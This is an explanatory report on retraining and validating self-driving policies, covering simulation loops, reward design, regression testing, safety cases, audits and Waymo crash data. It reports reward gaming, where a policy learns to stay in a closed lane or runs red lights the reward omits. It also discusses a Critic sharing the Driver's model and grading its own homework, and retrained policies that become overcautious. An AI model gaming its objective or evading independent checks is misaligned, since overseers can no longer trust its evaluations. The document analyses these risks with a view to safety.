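A policy can learn to recover from its mistakes by practicing from the positions they lead to. Replaying a recording doesn't allow this, because the recorded vehicles don't react to the car. If the car brakes earlier than it did in the recording, the van behind drives straight through it. In a closed-loop simulation, the van brakes too, and the policy has to continue from the situation its braking created.

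Scores from replayed recordings can be very misleading. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that older scores of this kind were almost uncorrelated with results in a closed-loop simulator. Elluswamy also says a model can look excellent on recordings and still drive badly.

Waymo trains its driving system, which it calls the Driver, using two learning loops. In the inner loop, the Driver practices in the Simulator and receives rewards or penalties for its actions. In the outer loop, the Critic flags an event from the road, Waymo generates a better response and retrains the Driver, and the Critic checks in simulation that the fault is fixed. Waymo then decides whether the new version is safe enough to release.

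Waymo (2026) describes a simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes. The simulator produces camera and lidar data, and engineers can change the weather, the time of day or the behavior of other road users. They can also rerun a real drive along a different route. They could turn one recording of the closed lane into hundreds of scenes, some in rain, some with more cones lying down, and some with a cyclist in the lane the car needs.

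Waymo hasn't published results for this cycle, but *World Engine* (2026), a research project with Huawei, reports results for a similar one. The researchers ran a driving model on recorded scenes and picked out 5,340 in which its planned path hit something or left the road. They rebuilt those scenes in 3D, used another model to vary the traffic, and trained the driving model further. The share of rare four-second test scenes that it completed without colliding or leaving the road rose from 74% to 89%. The researchers extrapolate that achieving this with ordinary recordings alone would have taken roughly ten times as much data.

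They then applied the method to Huawei's driver-assistance system. Collisions with vehicles cutting in fell by 45.5% in simulation. On about 200 kilometers of Shanghai roads, the retrained model needed no interventions, while the original needed one. The road result is weak evidence, because a model that needs one intervention per 200 kilometers on average would have a 37% chance of completing the test without one.

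### What the reward leaves out

The practice in these simulators uses reinforcement learning. The policy tries different actions, a scoring rule gives each result a number, and training makes the actions with better results more likely. *World Engine* uses an objective of this form:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t-\lambda\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at time $t$, and $\gamma$, which is normally just below 1, gives later rewards slightly less weight. The KL term measures how much the new policy $\pi$ differs from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the policy before retraining, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for that difference.

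The policy learns whatever earns a high score, so it may not learn safe behavior that the scoring rule leaves out. If the rule rewards progress and penalizes only collisions, the policy scores best by staying in an empty closed lane, because merging takes time and driving in a closed lane carries no penalty. Likewise, a rule that rewards avoiding collisions may fail to teach a car to slow down near a school when no child is in sight.

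*AXE* (2026), a technical report on an entry in a simulated driving challenge, acknowledges omissions of this kind. The entry's planner chooses paths by how well they avoid collisions, stay on the road, make progress and resemble recorded driving. The labels it learned from don't include the color of traffic lights, so it can drive through a red light.

A less obvious omission from the reward made Zhu and colleagues' planner more dangerous. The reward scored the quality of each complete planned path, and this score hardly changed if the first part was too fast. Training with this reward raised the planner's average score on recordings from 0.784 to 0.809, but collisions in closed-loop tests rose from 7.8% to 12.2%. Collisions fell to 1.9% when they applied the same scoring to what the car did over repeated replans and added a reward for starting each path at a humanlike speed. These percentages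 can't be used to estimate crash rates on the road, because there were only 90 test events and half were chosen because the original planner had failed in them. On a public dataset, the flawed reward slightly improved the success rate, so a developer could use such a reward for some time without noticing the problem.

In *Foundation models For autonomous driving*, the slides from a talk, Waymo engineer Vanhoucke warns that training on an incomplete objective can create safety hazards. The slides show people ranking a model's outputs so that further training can favor the ones they prefer. After this training, a traffic model that had passed too close to a pedestrian yielded instead. Such rankings can capture preferences that are hard to write as a formula, but people can't rank a path correctly if they miss the hazard.

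### Side effects of retraining

A driving policy uses many of the same parameters to handle cones, cyclists and school buses. When training changes them to improve one behavior, it can alter others. *World Engine* measured this by giving the same model different kinds of further training:

| Further training | Rare scenes passed | Progress in rare scenes | Score in common scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
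| None | 73.7% | 46.7 | 85.6 |
| Recordings of common scenes | 69.6% | 51.0 | 87.7 |
| Synthetic replays of rare scenes | 87.2% | 32.5 | 82.6 |
| Reactive simulation with varied traffic | 88.9% | 47.7 | 89.0 |

Training on common scenes made the model better at those and worse at rare ones. Training on replays of rare scenes had the opposite effect and also made the model much more hesitant. Hesitancy makes collisions less likely, but it can cause a robotaxi to block a street. Training in reactive simulation avoided both the trade-off between common and rare scenes and the hesitancy.

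Too much training can also do harm. In *MindDrive* (2025), extra rounds of reinforcement learning reduced a driving model's success rate from 55% to 45%. The researchers attribute the drop to forgetting, in which a model adapts to recent experience and loses what it learned earlier. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) describes a driving model that overlooked curbs and rocks, even though the general-purpose model it was built from could recognize them.

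Developers can limit forgetting by penalizing large changes, as in the formula above, by mixing old examples with new ones, or by training only added parameters. The Huawei experiment used five clips of common driving for each generated clip. *AXE* kept the planner's 48.3 million original parameters fixed and trained about half a million added ones. *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a method that reduced forgetting by 41% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning on the whole planner.

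These methods help, but it is unclear how well they work over many updates. *World Engine* reports that repeating its whole process several times tended to make the policy unstable. It suggests that the model, with 58 million parameters, may have been too small to absorb repeated corrections. Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, calls the problem "whack-a-mole", because fixing one thing breaks another. He proposes a model large enough to learn from all the data together. That may well work better than a series of patches, but the model must still be small enough to run on the car's computer.

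Waymo also has to distill a new student model from the retrained teacher, and the student may not learn the teacher's better response to fallen cones.

### How closely simulation matches the road

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) points out that a simulator can differ from the road in what the sensors receive, how other road users behave, and how the car moves. A simulator that matches the road well in one of these respects may not match it in the others.

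The realism of a simulator's images can affect how a car drives in it. *Cam2Sim* (2026) compared an automated car's behavior on a real road, in a standard simulator and in a photorealistic version, with three runs of each. The car failed every run in the standard simulator but completed every run in the photorealistic one, where it also stayed closer to the path it took on the real road. Engineers who relied on the standard simulator might have spent weeks trying to fix a fault that existed only there.

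Simulators can also get the car's motion wrong. In a test of stunt driving, *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) found that the simulator gave 3.5 to 11 times the vehicle's real peak sideways acceleration, but only about a tenth of its real peak roll. The researchers discovered the error only by comparing the simulation with a real vehicle. Robotaxis don't perform stunts, so their simulators are probably much more accurate in normal driving, but they may be less accurate in emergency swerves.

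*Sim2Val* (2025) reports more encouraging results. It took events from road tests, such as intersections and curves, replayed two seconds of each, and simulated the next eight. Measures such as the distance to the nearest road user correlated highly with those from the real car, which makes simulation useful for comparing policies. But high correlation doesn't guarantee correct values. If a simulator doubled every distance, its distances would still correlate perfectly with the real ones.

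Companies make stronger claims about their simulators. Waabi, which develops self-driving vehicles, told Axios (*Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*, 2026) that its simulator had a "realism score" of 99.7%, based on Waabi's own method of comparing the same driving in simulation and reality. Waymo cited internal benchmarks without giving a number. *X-World 1.6* (2026), about another simulator used to train driving policies, reports that internal road testers noticed improvements but gives no quantitative road results.

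Developers often most need simulation for the scenes that are hardest to check against real driving. Waymo can simulate a car encountering a tornado or an elephant, but it has few real encounters to compare with the simulation. Waymo also says that simulators which reconstruct recorded scenes produce visual errors when the car strays too far from its original route, and that its own generative model avoids this. That is an advantage, but a generated pedestrian can look convincing and still walk or hesitate in a way that real pedestrians don't. *World Engine* reports that its traffic model is particularly weak at imitating pedestrians and cyclists.

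### One model behind the Driver, Simulator and Critic

Waymo builds the Driver, Simulator and Critic from a single foundation model. It adapts that model into a large teacher model for each job, then distills a smaller student model from each teacher. An improvement or an error in the foundation model can therefore carry over to all three.

Suppose the foundation model treats a cone lying on its side much like litter, so the Driver enters a closed lane. The Critic reviews the recording, classifies the objects in the lane as litter, and flags nothing. The Simulator generates closed lanes with mostly upright cones, so the Driver passes its tests. Neither the review nor the tests reveal the error, because the Critic and the Simulator share the foundation model's mistake.

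Waymo argues that without a discerning Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". This is a good argument for many kinds of error, because the Critic has more time than the Driver and can examine what happened afterward. A barrier that the Driver noticed too late is obvious in hindsight. The Critic can also use the foundation model's readable list of objects to check simple facts, such as how close the car came to a cyclist. But hindsight is less useful when an error has no immediate consequence. For example, a car that illegally passes a stopped school bus usually doesn't hit anyone or brake hard.

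*Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a review of self-improving robots, argues that a verifier that judges changes to itself could learn to meet its own standard without getting better. It calls for an outside evaluator that the system can't read, train on or change. Waymo's Critic both helps train the Driver and checks the fixes, so the Driver may learn to satisfy the same system that later approves it. Waymo could reduce this risk by using separate versions of the Critic or different data for the two jobs, but it doesn't say in its posts whether it does. The risk also applies to Tesla, which Elluswamy says can train its policy and its simulator on the same dataset.

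Philip Koopman told Axios, "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" Missy Cummings went further, telling Axios that using simulated data both to build and to validate these models will lead to deaths. Waymo responded by citing its crash record. That record comes from outside the simulator and is evidence that shared errors have not made the Driver dangerous overall. It is much weaker evidence about whether the Critic overlooks a particular fault, especially one that rarely causes a crash.

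Riders' complaints, police citations and remote agents' notes could help answer that question, because people produce them without using the foundation model. If people reported 100 cases of illegal or dangerous driving and the Critic had already flagged 80 of them, it would be missing about one in five events of the kind that people report. Waymo has published no such comparison. Even a good result would not rule out faults that people also miss, but a rider's complaint that the car drove through roadworks could still give engineers an example that all three models had missed.

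## How a new release is judged safe enough

After retraining a driving policy to recognize fallen cones, a developer has to decide whether to put it in every car. It tests the new release in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads, compares the results with the current release's, and asks senior staff to approve it. Waymo has published the twelve criteria it uses for this decision, but not the scores a release must reach. The hardest part is finding out what the retraining has made worse, because a release can fail half as many tests as the old one and still be more dangerous.

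### From retraining to approval

Suppose the retrained policy now merges left before a row of fallen cones. Engineers first list everything that differs from the current release: the policy, any change to the validation layer, and any new roads or weather the cars may drive in. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company applies the same analysis to safety-relevant software updates as to a new city or vehicle type.

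Next, the engineers consider what else the change could affect. A policy that responds more strongly to cones might brake for a stack of them on the back of a truck, so the engineers need to test it around trucks carrying cones as well as at lane closures.

Engineers then run scenario tests, which are short situations with a condition for passing, such as merging before the cones without forcing another car to brake hard. After that, they simulate ordinary driving on a large scale to find problems that nobody thought to write a scenario for. A simulator never matches the road exactly, so they also drive real cars on a closed track and then on public roads, usually with someone ready to take over. If the car does badly at any stage, they change the driving software and repeat most of the tests.

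The last steps are a review of all the results and a formal decision. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe how Waymo handles them. All nine authors work for the company. Their standard, the "absence of unreasonable risk", allows some risk to remain as long as it is acceptably low. Reviewers apply twelve criteria:

| Criterion | What reviewers examine | What they compare it with |
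|---|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design limits and foreseeable misuse | Risk targets |
| Cybersecurity | Weaknesses an attacker could use | Difficulty and consequences of an attack |
| Verification and validation | Whether each written requirement passes its tests | Risk from requirements that haven't passed |
| Collision avoidance | Conflicts started by other road users | A model of an attentive human driver |
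| Predicted collision risk | Crashes per million miles, by severity | Human crash rates and earlier releases |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slowing and stranded cars | Target rates |
| Rules of the road | Compliance in tests and on the road | Minimum scores and target rates |
| Vulnerable road users | Events near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Targets that depend on the context |
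| High severity | Situations that could cause serious injury | Required coverage and driving skill |
| Conservative severity | Software bugs, judged by their worst plausible result | Completion of all bug reviews |
| Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behavior | A "very low" level of risk |
| Field safety | New hazards seen in service | Need for immediate action, including suspension |

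### Which pass marks are public

Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets, arguing that industry and regulators first need to agree on which measures to use. An outsider can therefore learn that Waymo compares its predicted crash rate with a human one, but not whether a release has to be 10% or 80% better. Waymo calls its model of a human driver NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"). Waymo probably used it to estimate that an attentive driver would have hit the girl in Santa Monica at 14 mph.

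BMW has also published the method it used to release a Level 3 system for motorway traffic jams, in *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025). The paper states that its examples, especially the numbers, are simplified for clarity and not fully realistic. The examples also don't include BMW's real pass marks.

Zoox judges a release by one figure, which The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) describes as the predicted number of miles per collision, injury or death, with a target based on human driving. The figure adds up the risks from the driving software, the vehicle and the company's operations. CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), which reproduces Zoox's own description, says the company checks the combined risk against its targets before any safety-relevant release.

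Favarò and colleagues don't think anyone can yet add up all the risks of such a complex system in this way. They have a good case, since Zoox has driven only about three million miles, far too few to measure a death rate directly, and has to estimate that part of the figure by modeling. With a single total, a release that drives slightly worse could also pass because the company had improved its vehicle maintenance. But Zoox's method at least produces a prediction that can be tested against later crashes, whereas Waymo's overall judgment is harder for an outsider to check.

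At Waymo, each criterion has an owner who writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior leaders uses these reports to make a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board also approves the targets, and Waymo sets or reconfirms them before each evaluation, which makes it harder to lower a target after a disappointing result. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although Favarò and colleagues say that a single event has blocked an entire deployment.

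The board can also approve a release with limits on where it drives, how quickly it reaches the fleet and how many miles it covers. If a release would cause one serious crash every 10 million miles, a limit of one million miles reduces the expected number of such crashes to 0.1. The limit gives staff time to notice a problem before it reaches the whole fleet, though it doesn't make the car drive better.

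### A better total can hide a new danger

A regression is a situation that the old release handled correctly and the new one does not. To find regressions, engineers run both releases on the same scenarios and compare the results one by one.

Suppose the old release fails 100 of 10,000 scenarios and the new one fails 50. Of those 50, the old release passed 30:

| | New release passes | New release fails | Total |
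|---|---|---|---|
| Old release passes | 9,870 | 30 | 9,900 |
| Old release fails | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 9,950 | 50 | 10,000 |

The new release fixed 80 failures and introduced 30. The failure rate fell from 1% to 0.5%, but the new release fails 0.3% of the scenarios that the old one passed. Someone who looks only at the totals sees 50 fewer failures and misses the 30 new ones.

Those 30 may matter more than the 80. Perhaps the old release sometimes scraped a curb beside fallen cones, while the new one sometimes fails to brake for a pedestrian. To compare them, engineers need to estimate how often cars meet each situation (its exposure) and how much harm a failure would do (its severity). The change in expected harm is

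$$\Delta H=\sum_s e_s\,h_s\,(n_s-o_s)$$

where $e_s$ is the number of times cars meet scenario $s$ per million miles and $h_s$ is the harm from a failure. The values $n_s$ and $o_s$ are 1 if the new or old release fails, and 0 if it passes. A positive result means the new release is more harmful.

Suppose cars meet each of the 80 fixed situations 10 times per million miles, and each failure there does one unit of harm. The fixes then prevent 80 × 10 × 1 = 800 units of harm per million miles. If cars meet each of the 30 situations where the new release newly fails once per million miles, and each failure does 100 units of harm, the new failures add 30 × 1 × 100 = 3,000 units. The new release therefore causes 2,200 more units of harm per million miles than the old one, even though it fails in half as many situations.

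Whether the new release is better depends heavily on how often cars meet the situations it handles worse. If they meet each of the 30 situations only once in 10 million miles, the regressions add 300 units and the new release is better by 500. The two releases break even at about once in 3.75 million miles. Engineers may not know the rate that precisely, especially for a situation that the fleet has met only a few times.

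Judging severity also means deciding how many scraped curbs are as bad as one injured pedestrian. A developer that decides this after seeing the results can make almost any release look acceptable. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes comparing the likelihood and severity of failures with criteria for tolerable risk. This works best if the developer sets those criteria before seeing the results.

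A stricter rule would reject any release with a regression. This makes sense for a short list of situations, such as stopped school buses, but applying it to all 10,000 scenarios would probably block almost every retrained policy. It would also keep the old release on the road, with 80 failures the developer already knows how to fix. It is usually better to retrain the policy on the 30 new failures and test it again, or to keep the cars away from those situations in the meantime.

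Some apparent regressions are due to chance, because simulated pedestrians and sensor noise can vary between runs. If a release passes each of 100 borderline scenarios half the time, comparing two runs of the same release will show about 25 regressions and 25 fixes. Engineers therefore need to repeat the borderline scenarios before deciding that a new release is worse.

Waymo's published criteria address part of this problem. The company compares a new release's predicted collisions with those of earlier releases, examines dangerous situations separately and judges bugs by their worst plausible result. But its collision-avoidance test scores scenarios in groups, and good results can offset bad ones within a group, so a regression could go unnoticed unless another check found it. Waymo doesn't publish how many regressions its releases contain or how many it accepts.

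### The safety case

Test results need an explanation of why they are enough. A safety case provides it by connecting a claim to evidence through an argument. For a school bus, a small part of one might look like this, with invented test numbers:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car stays stopped for a school bus until the bus folds in its stop arms. |
| Argument | The car detects the bus in time, recognizes its signals and doesn't move while they may be active. |
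| Evidence | The release passed 2,000 simulated encounters and 50 runs on a closed track. |
| Reason for doubt | A remote agent may wrongly tell the car that the signals are off. |

All the evidence in the example could be true and the claim still false if none of the tests included a wrong answer from a remote agent. A remote agent gave a wrong answer in Austin. Safety engineers call a reason for doubt like this a defeater.

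A complete safety case covers everything from brakes to staff training. Aurora, the self-driving truck company, promised not to launch driverless trucks until it had closed its safety case by supporting every claim in it. At the end of October 2024, Aurora put its progress at 97% on a measure of readiness. Such a percentage helps in managing the work, but it doesn't show how dangerous the unfinished 3% might be.

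Under the technical standard UL 4600, the developer should write a safety case that addresses a list of topics and have it independently assessed, but the developer chooses its own technology and pass marks. Another standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a camera that can't see through glare or driving software that misinterprets traffic cones. It requires the developer to reduce the risk from known dangerous situations and look for unknown ones.

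ISO/TS 5083 covers the whole life of Level 3 and Level 4 systems. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) summarizes its requirements after launch as monitoring, handling incidents, managing changes and maintaining the software. When the software changes, the developer should assess the impact, test for regressions, validate the system again and update the safety case. How much testing it must repeat depends on how well it can tell what has changed.

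### What survives a new policy

With conventional code, engineers can often trace the effects of a change. If they change how long a car waits after a passenger closes the door, they can find every part of the program that uses that waiting time. They may then reasonably skip repeating the emergency braking tests, although the change can sometimes affect braking unexpectedly through shared memory or timing.

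Retraining doesn't leave such a trail. If $f_\theta(x)$ is the policy's output for scene $x$ with parameters $\theta$, a small change $\Delta\theta$ alters the output by approximately

$$f_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(x)-f_\theta(x)\approx\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)\cdot\Delta\theta$$

Because the model uses the same parameters in different scenes, training it on traffic cones can also change how it responds to school buses. Most of these changes may be tiny, perhaps moving the car's planned path by a few millimeters, but engineers can't tell from a list of changed parameters which scenes will have large ones.

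Developers can run the new release and the previous one on a large collection of driving recordings and inspect the scenes where the planned paths differ most. This helps them decide where to test, but the recordings may not include a rare situation, and a small difference can grow once the car starts following the new path.

Learned software is hard to check because it lacks a complete specification and people can't readily inspect how it works, according to Czarnecki's lecture slides, *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*. One remedy is to specify at least part of what the software must do. In his sample requirement, the car must detect pedestrians on the road within 10 meters in no more than half a second, and miss no more than one in a billion.

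That requirement remains valid for every future policy, but the evidence that it is met may not. Engineers would need about three billion independent trials without a miss to show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below one in a billion. They could hardly repeat that for every release, so they would have to combine smaller tests with other safeguards, such as a second detector that they leave unchanged.

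Other parts of the safety case last longer:

| Part of the safety case | After the developer replaces the policy |
|---|---|
| Tests of the brakes and steering | Still valid if the hardware and the commands it receives are the same |
| List of hazards | Still useful, but engineers must look for new ones |
| Training of remote agents | Still valid unless the cars ask different kinds of questions |
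| Distance formula in the validation layer | The formula still holds, but its inputs need new tests if perception has changed |
| Scenario and simulation results | Engineers must run the tests again |
| Crash record of earlier releases | Indirect evidence, weaker if the driving has changed a lot |

Waymo uses data from earlier releases when they "remain behaviorally relevant". This is sensible, since discarding every past mile after each update would waste a lot of information. But reviewers need to know that the new release behaves similarly before they can decide that the old data still apply, and that similarity is part of what they are trying to establish. They could start by comparing the two releases directly in simulation, then give the old data less weight in situations where the releases behave differently.

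### Attempts to make repeated checks cheaper

Running every test after every update takes time, so researchers have tried to choose the most useful ones. Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates*, studied a simulated driver-assistance system with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. The car had to stay at least 20 meters behind the vehicle ahead and within one meter of the lane's center. The researchers combined seven vehicles with 22 road scenarios to produce 224 tests, which took 59 hours to run, and the original software passed them all.

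They then made five changes to the software, several of which amounted to deliberate faults. For each change, they ran the tests for the affected function. They also tried a way to skip some tests. If all seven vehicles had stayed about equally far from breaking a rule in a scenario before the update, the method tested only the one that had come closest and assumed the others would give the same result. The last column shows how many failures this missed when it skipped as many tests as it could:

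| Software change | Tests failed | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|
| Braking limited to 10% | 46 of 133 | 15% |
| Shorter following distance and weaker braking | 23 of 133 | 4% |
| Steering limited to 10% | 33 of 91 | 18% |
| Planning horizon cut from 30 steps to 7 | 25 of 91 | 68% |
| Road-curvature signal cut to 10% | 7 of 91 | 0% |

Skipping tests saved 26% to 30% of the running time, or about three to four hours, which isn't worthwhile if the method misses two-thirds of the failures. The method did worst when the researchers changed how far ahead the controller planned, perhaps because the old safety margins were then poor predictors of the new behavior. Retraining a driving policy could cause the same problem, but the experiment used conventional controllers, so it can't show how often this would happen with a learned policy.

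Bombarda and colleagues had better results when they used the safety margins to choose the order of the tests. Starting with the tests the old software had only narrowly passed, they needed three tests on average to find the first failure, compared with 5.3 in random order. An existing method that looks for sudden jumps in the car's signals needed only 1.6, but ordering by safety margin found failures earlier on average across the whole set. Engineers who change the order don't miss any failures as long as they eventually run all the tests. A developer with 100 computers could run 59 hours of simulations in about 36 minutes, so skipping some of them seems hard to justify. Choosing which tests to run matters more for track tests, which need real cars and staff.

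The experiment also shows that running all the tests is not enough if too few of them are demanding. With braking limited to 10%, the cruise control still passed 87 of 133 tests, presumably because those scenarios didn't require hard braking.

Chen and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases, to Wayve's end-to-end driving system. The method requires developers to look actively for defeaters, which are reasons the safety argument might be wrong, and to keep the safety case up to date as the system changes. The researchers divided development into 15 stages. For each stage, they called for claims about people, tools, methods, materials and working conditions, plus a check on the evidence for each of the five, making at least 150 smaller arguments in total.

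Their paper gives three parts of the result: the materials used to set requirements, the people who do the testing, and the methods used after launch. As evidence that the testers are competent, reviewers check their résumés for qualifications and experience. For software changes, the evidence is documented procedures for assessing impact, running new tests and updating the safety case, with audit reports on each.

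This would help a company notice it had forgotten to plan for regression tests. It gives little reason to believe a particular policy is safe, because a company can have an excellent procedure and still release a policy that doesn't respond to fallen cones. The published worksheets have no column for defeaters, although defeaters are central to the method. Chen and colleagues, who include a Wayve employee, acknowledge that their qualitative checks are not enough for complex evidence. They don't replace one Wayve policy with another and measure how much of the safety case still holds, which would be a much better test of whether the method works as the software changes.

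*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes reusable safety arguments for vision-language-action models, which take images and written instructions and produce driving actions. One pattern is for showing that the car rejects dangerous instructions, such as reversing toward a pedestrian, and the other is for showing that it accepts safe ones, since a car that refused every instruction would be useless. The researchers used nine driving situations, including intersections, lane changes and reversing, to break both claims into smaller ones.

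They tried the patterns on SimLingo, a camera-based model that drives in the CARLA simulator. The work shows how to organize the argument, but it doesn't measure how often SimLingo obeys a dangerous instruction. Robotaxi passengers don't normally tell the car when to overtake, so the patterns may be more relevant to advice from remote agents. After the Austin incident, for example, a developer could add "the car rejects a false answer about a stopped school bus" as a claim and test it in every release. The claim and argument could stay in the safety case for years, but engineers would have to replace the test results for each release.

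### The developer judges its own work

A developer loses money when it delays a release, and the people who approve the release work for the developer. Even if they are honest, they may interpret doubtful results too favorably. They may also share the engineers' assumptions, such as which situations are too unlikely to test.

Companies try to reduce this risk by separating roles. Waymo assigns different people to write the safety case and to run the safety methods it describes, and has another internal reviewer look for bias. Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self Assessment 2026* (2026) describes a Safety Review Board and a "Red Button" program through which employees can report concerns anonymously. Such boards sometimes act against the company's immediate interest. In a recall filing published by NHTSA (2026), Zoox says its Safety Committee decided on July 7 to recall software after a single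 event involving an active fire scene. But that decision followed the event and weeks of talks with the regulator, so it doesn't show how readily the committee would block a release.

Aurora also has a Safety Advisory Board of outside experts, including former heads of NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Aurora says the board offers advice and feedback. Unlike Waymo's Safety Board, an advisory board doesn't have the power to approve or reject a release.

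Outside auditors provide more distance, although they have examined different things:

| Audit | What the auditors examined | Reported driving tests |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's first responder program, 2024 | How the company and its cars deal with emergency services | Yes, on a closed course |
| Aurora's safety management, 2024 | Safety policies and culture, including staff interviews | No |
| Waymo's safety case program, 2025 | Documents, procedures and staff interviews | No |
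| Aurora's safety case | Its structure and a sample of the evidence | No |

TÜV SÜD, the certification company that also audited Waymo's remote assistance, carried out both Waymo audits in the table. Waymo (2025) reports that the auditors checked how it makes claims, finds evidence and manages its safety case, and confirmed that the program met an industry guideline and ISO 15026-2, a standard that covers safety cases. This is evidence that Waymo follows an orderly process. In that account, Waymo doesn't say that TÜV SÜD repeated any simulations or judged whether a particular release should go into service.

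The earlier audit examined the car's behavior more directly. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024) reports that TÜV SÜD took part in closed-course tests of whether the car could recognize officers' instructions and handle active accident scenes. Those results apply most directly to the software Waymo was using at the time.

The 2024 audit of Aurora looked at its safety management and included an interview with its chief executive, according to an announcement on Business Wire. A later audit examined the evidence in more depth. Truck News' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora’s autonomous trucking safety case* reports that the engineering firm Edge Case spent three months comparing the safety case with UL 4600 and other guidance, and found the case well structured and actively maintained. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's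 board, although Aurora says he had no role in selecting the project or influencing its findings. An assessor with no such connection would be more convincing.

A three-month audit may also finish after the developer has replaced the driving policy whose test results the auditors examined. Auditing the developer's release process avoids this problem because the process changes more slowly, but a bad release can still pass a sound process.

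An outside assessor could keep a private collection of scenarios and run every new release on it before approval. Engineers couldn't train the driving software on those scenarios, so a good score would be stronger evidence of safety than one on the company's own tests. The assessor could publish the number and severity of regressions without revealing the scenarios. Most of the testing could take hours instead of months. However, the assessor would need a realistic simulator and access to the driving software, which developers may be reluctant to provide.

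## What crash records can show about software that keeps changing

Crashes on public roads are evidence that doesn't depend on a developer's simulator. Waymo's cars injure people much less often per mile than human drivers in the same cities, over enough miles that luck is an unlikely explanation. But this record combines many software releases. A single release may be in service for only a few weeks, which is too short to measure its death rate or to detect that it is slightly less safe than the last one.

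### The record to June 2026

Waymo's latest safety data covers 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area:

| Crash outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

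The crash counts are calculated from the percentages and the numbers of crashes avoided that Waymo publishes. The intervals show which true reductions are reasonably compatible with those counts. They come from the exact Poisson method, a standard calculation for rare events, which here treats the human rate as exactly known. The interval for serious injuries is the widest because there were only about three such crashes, but even six would have meant a 90% reduction.

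The reduction in injury crashes varies by type of crash. Waymo cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers over the same distance. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected, a reduction of only 48%. In many of these, another driver probably hit the Waymo car from behind, which its software can do less to prevent.

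Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. Kusano and colleagues found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles and later extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles. The reduction has stayed near 80% as the mileage has grown and Waymo has kept replacing its software.

### Building the human benchmark

To estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had, Waymo starts with police records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It then gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most, because dense city districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones.

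Waymo counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. When two human drivers hit each other, there is one crash but two crashed vehicles, whereas a crash involving a robotaxi usually includes only one vehicle from the fleet. In 2022, US drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the lower figure would make it look about 70% worse than it is.

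Police records also miss many crashes. NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to compensate. Without this correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate may not fit every city. It makes no correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, so it probably slightly understates its reductions in those crashes.

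### An independent comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, dealt with unreported crashes differently. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 crashes that several developers had reported to the federal government. They judged that 22% were crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police.

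Waymo had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers (95% interval 60% to 75%). Injury crashes were 81% lower (68% to 89%).

Teoh and colleagues judged subjectively which crashes were too minor to report, but their judgments fit other information in the reports. Police were involved in 16% of the crashes that the researchers considered too minor and 68% of those they considered reportable.

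The two analyses differ most on Austin and San Francisco. In Austin, IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, based on only two Waymo crashes, while Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable may explain the low IIHS figure for San Francisco. Waymo also uses a much higher human benchmark for injury crashes there, 6.71 per million miles compared with 1.27 for IIHS. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest may come from geography, since IIHS used the whole urbanized area and Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive. Waymo's own latest San Francisco rate, 0.67, is still 47% below the IIHS benchmark with no correction.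 The choice of benchmark greatly affects the size of the benefit, but Waymo's San Francisco rate is lower than both benchmarks.

### Objections to the comparison

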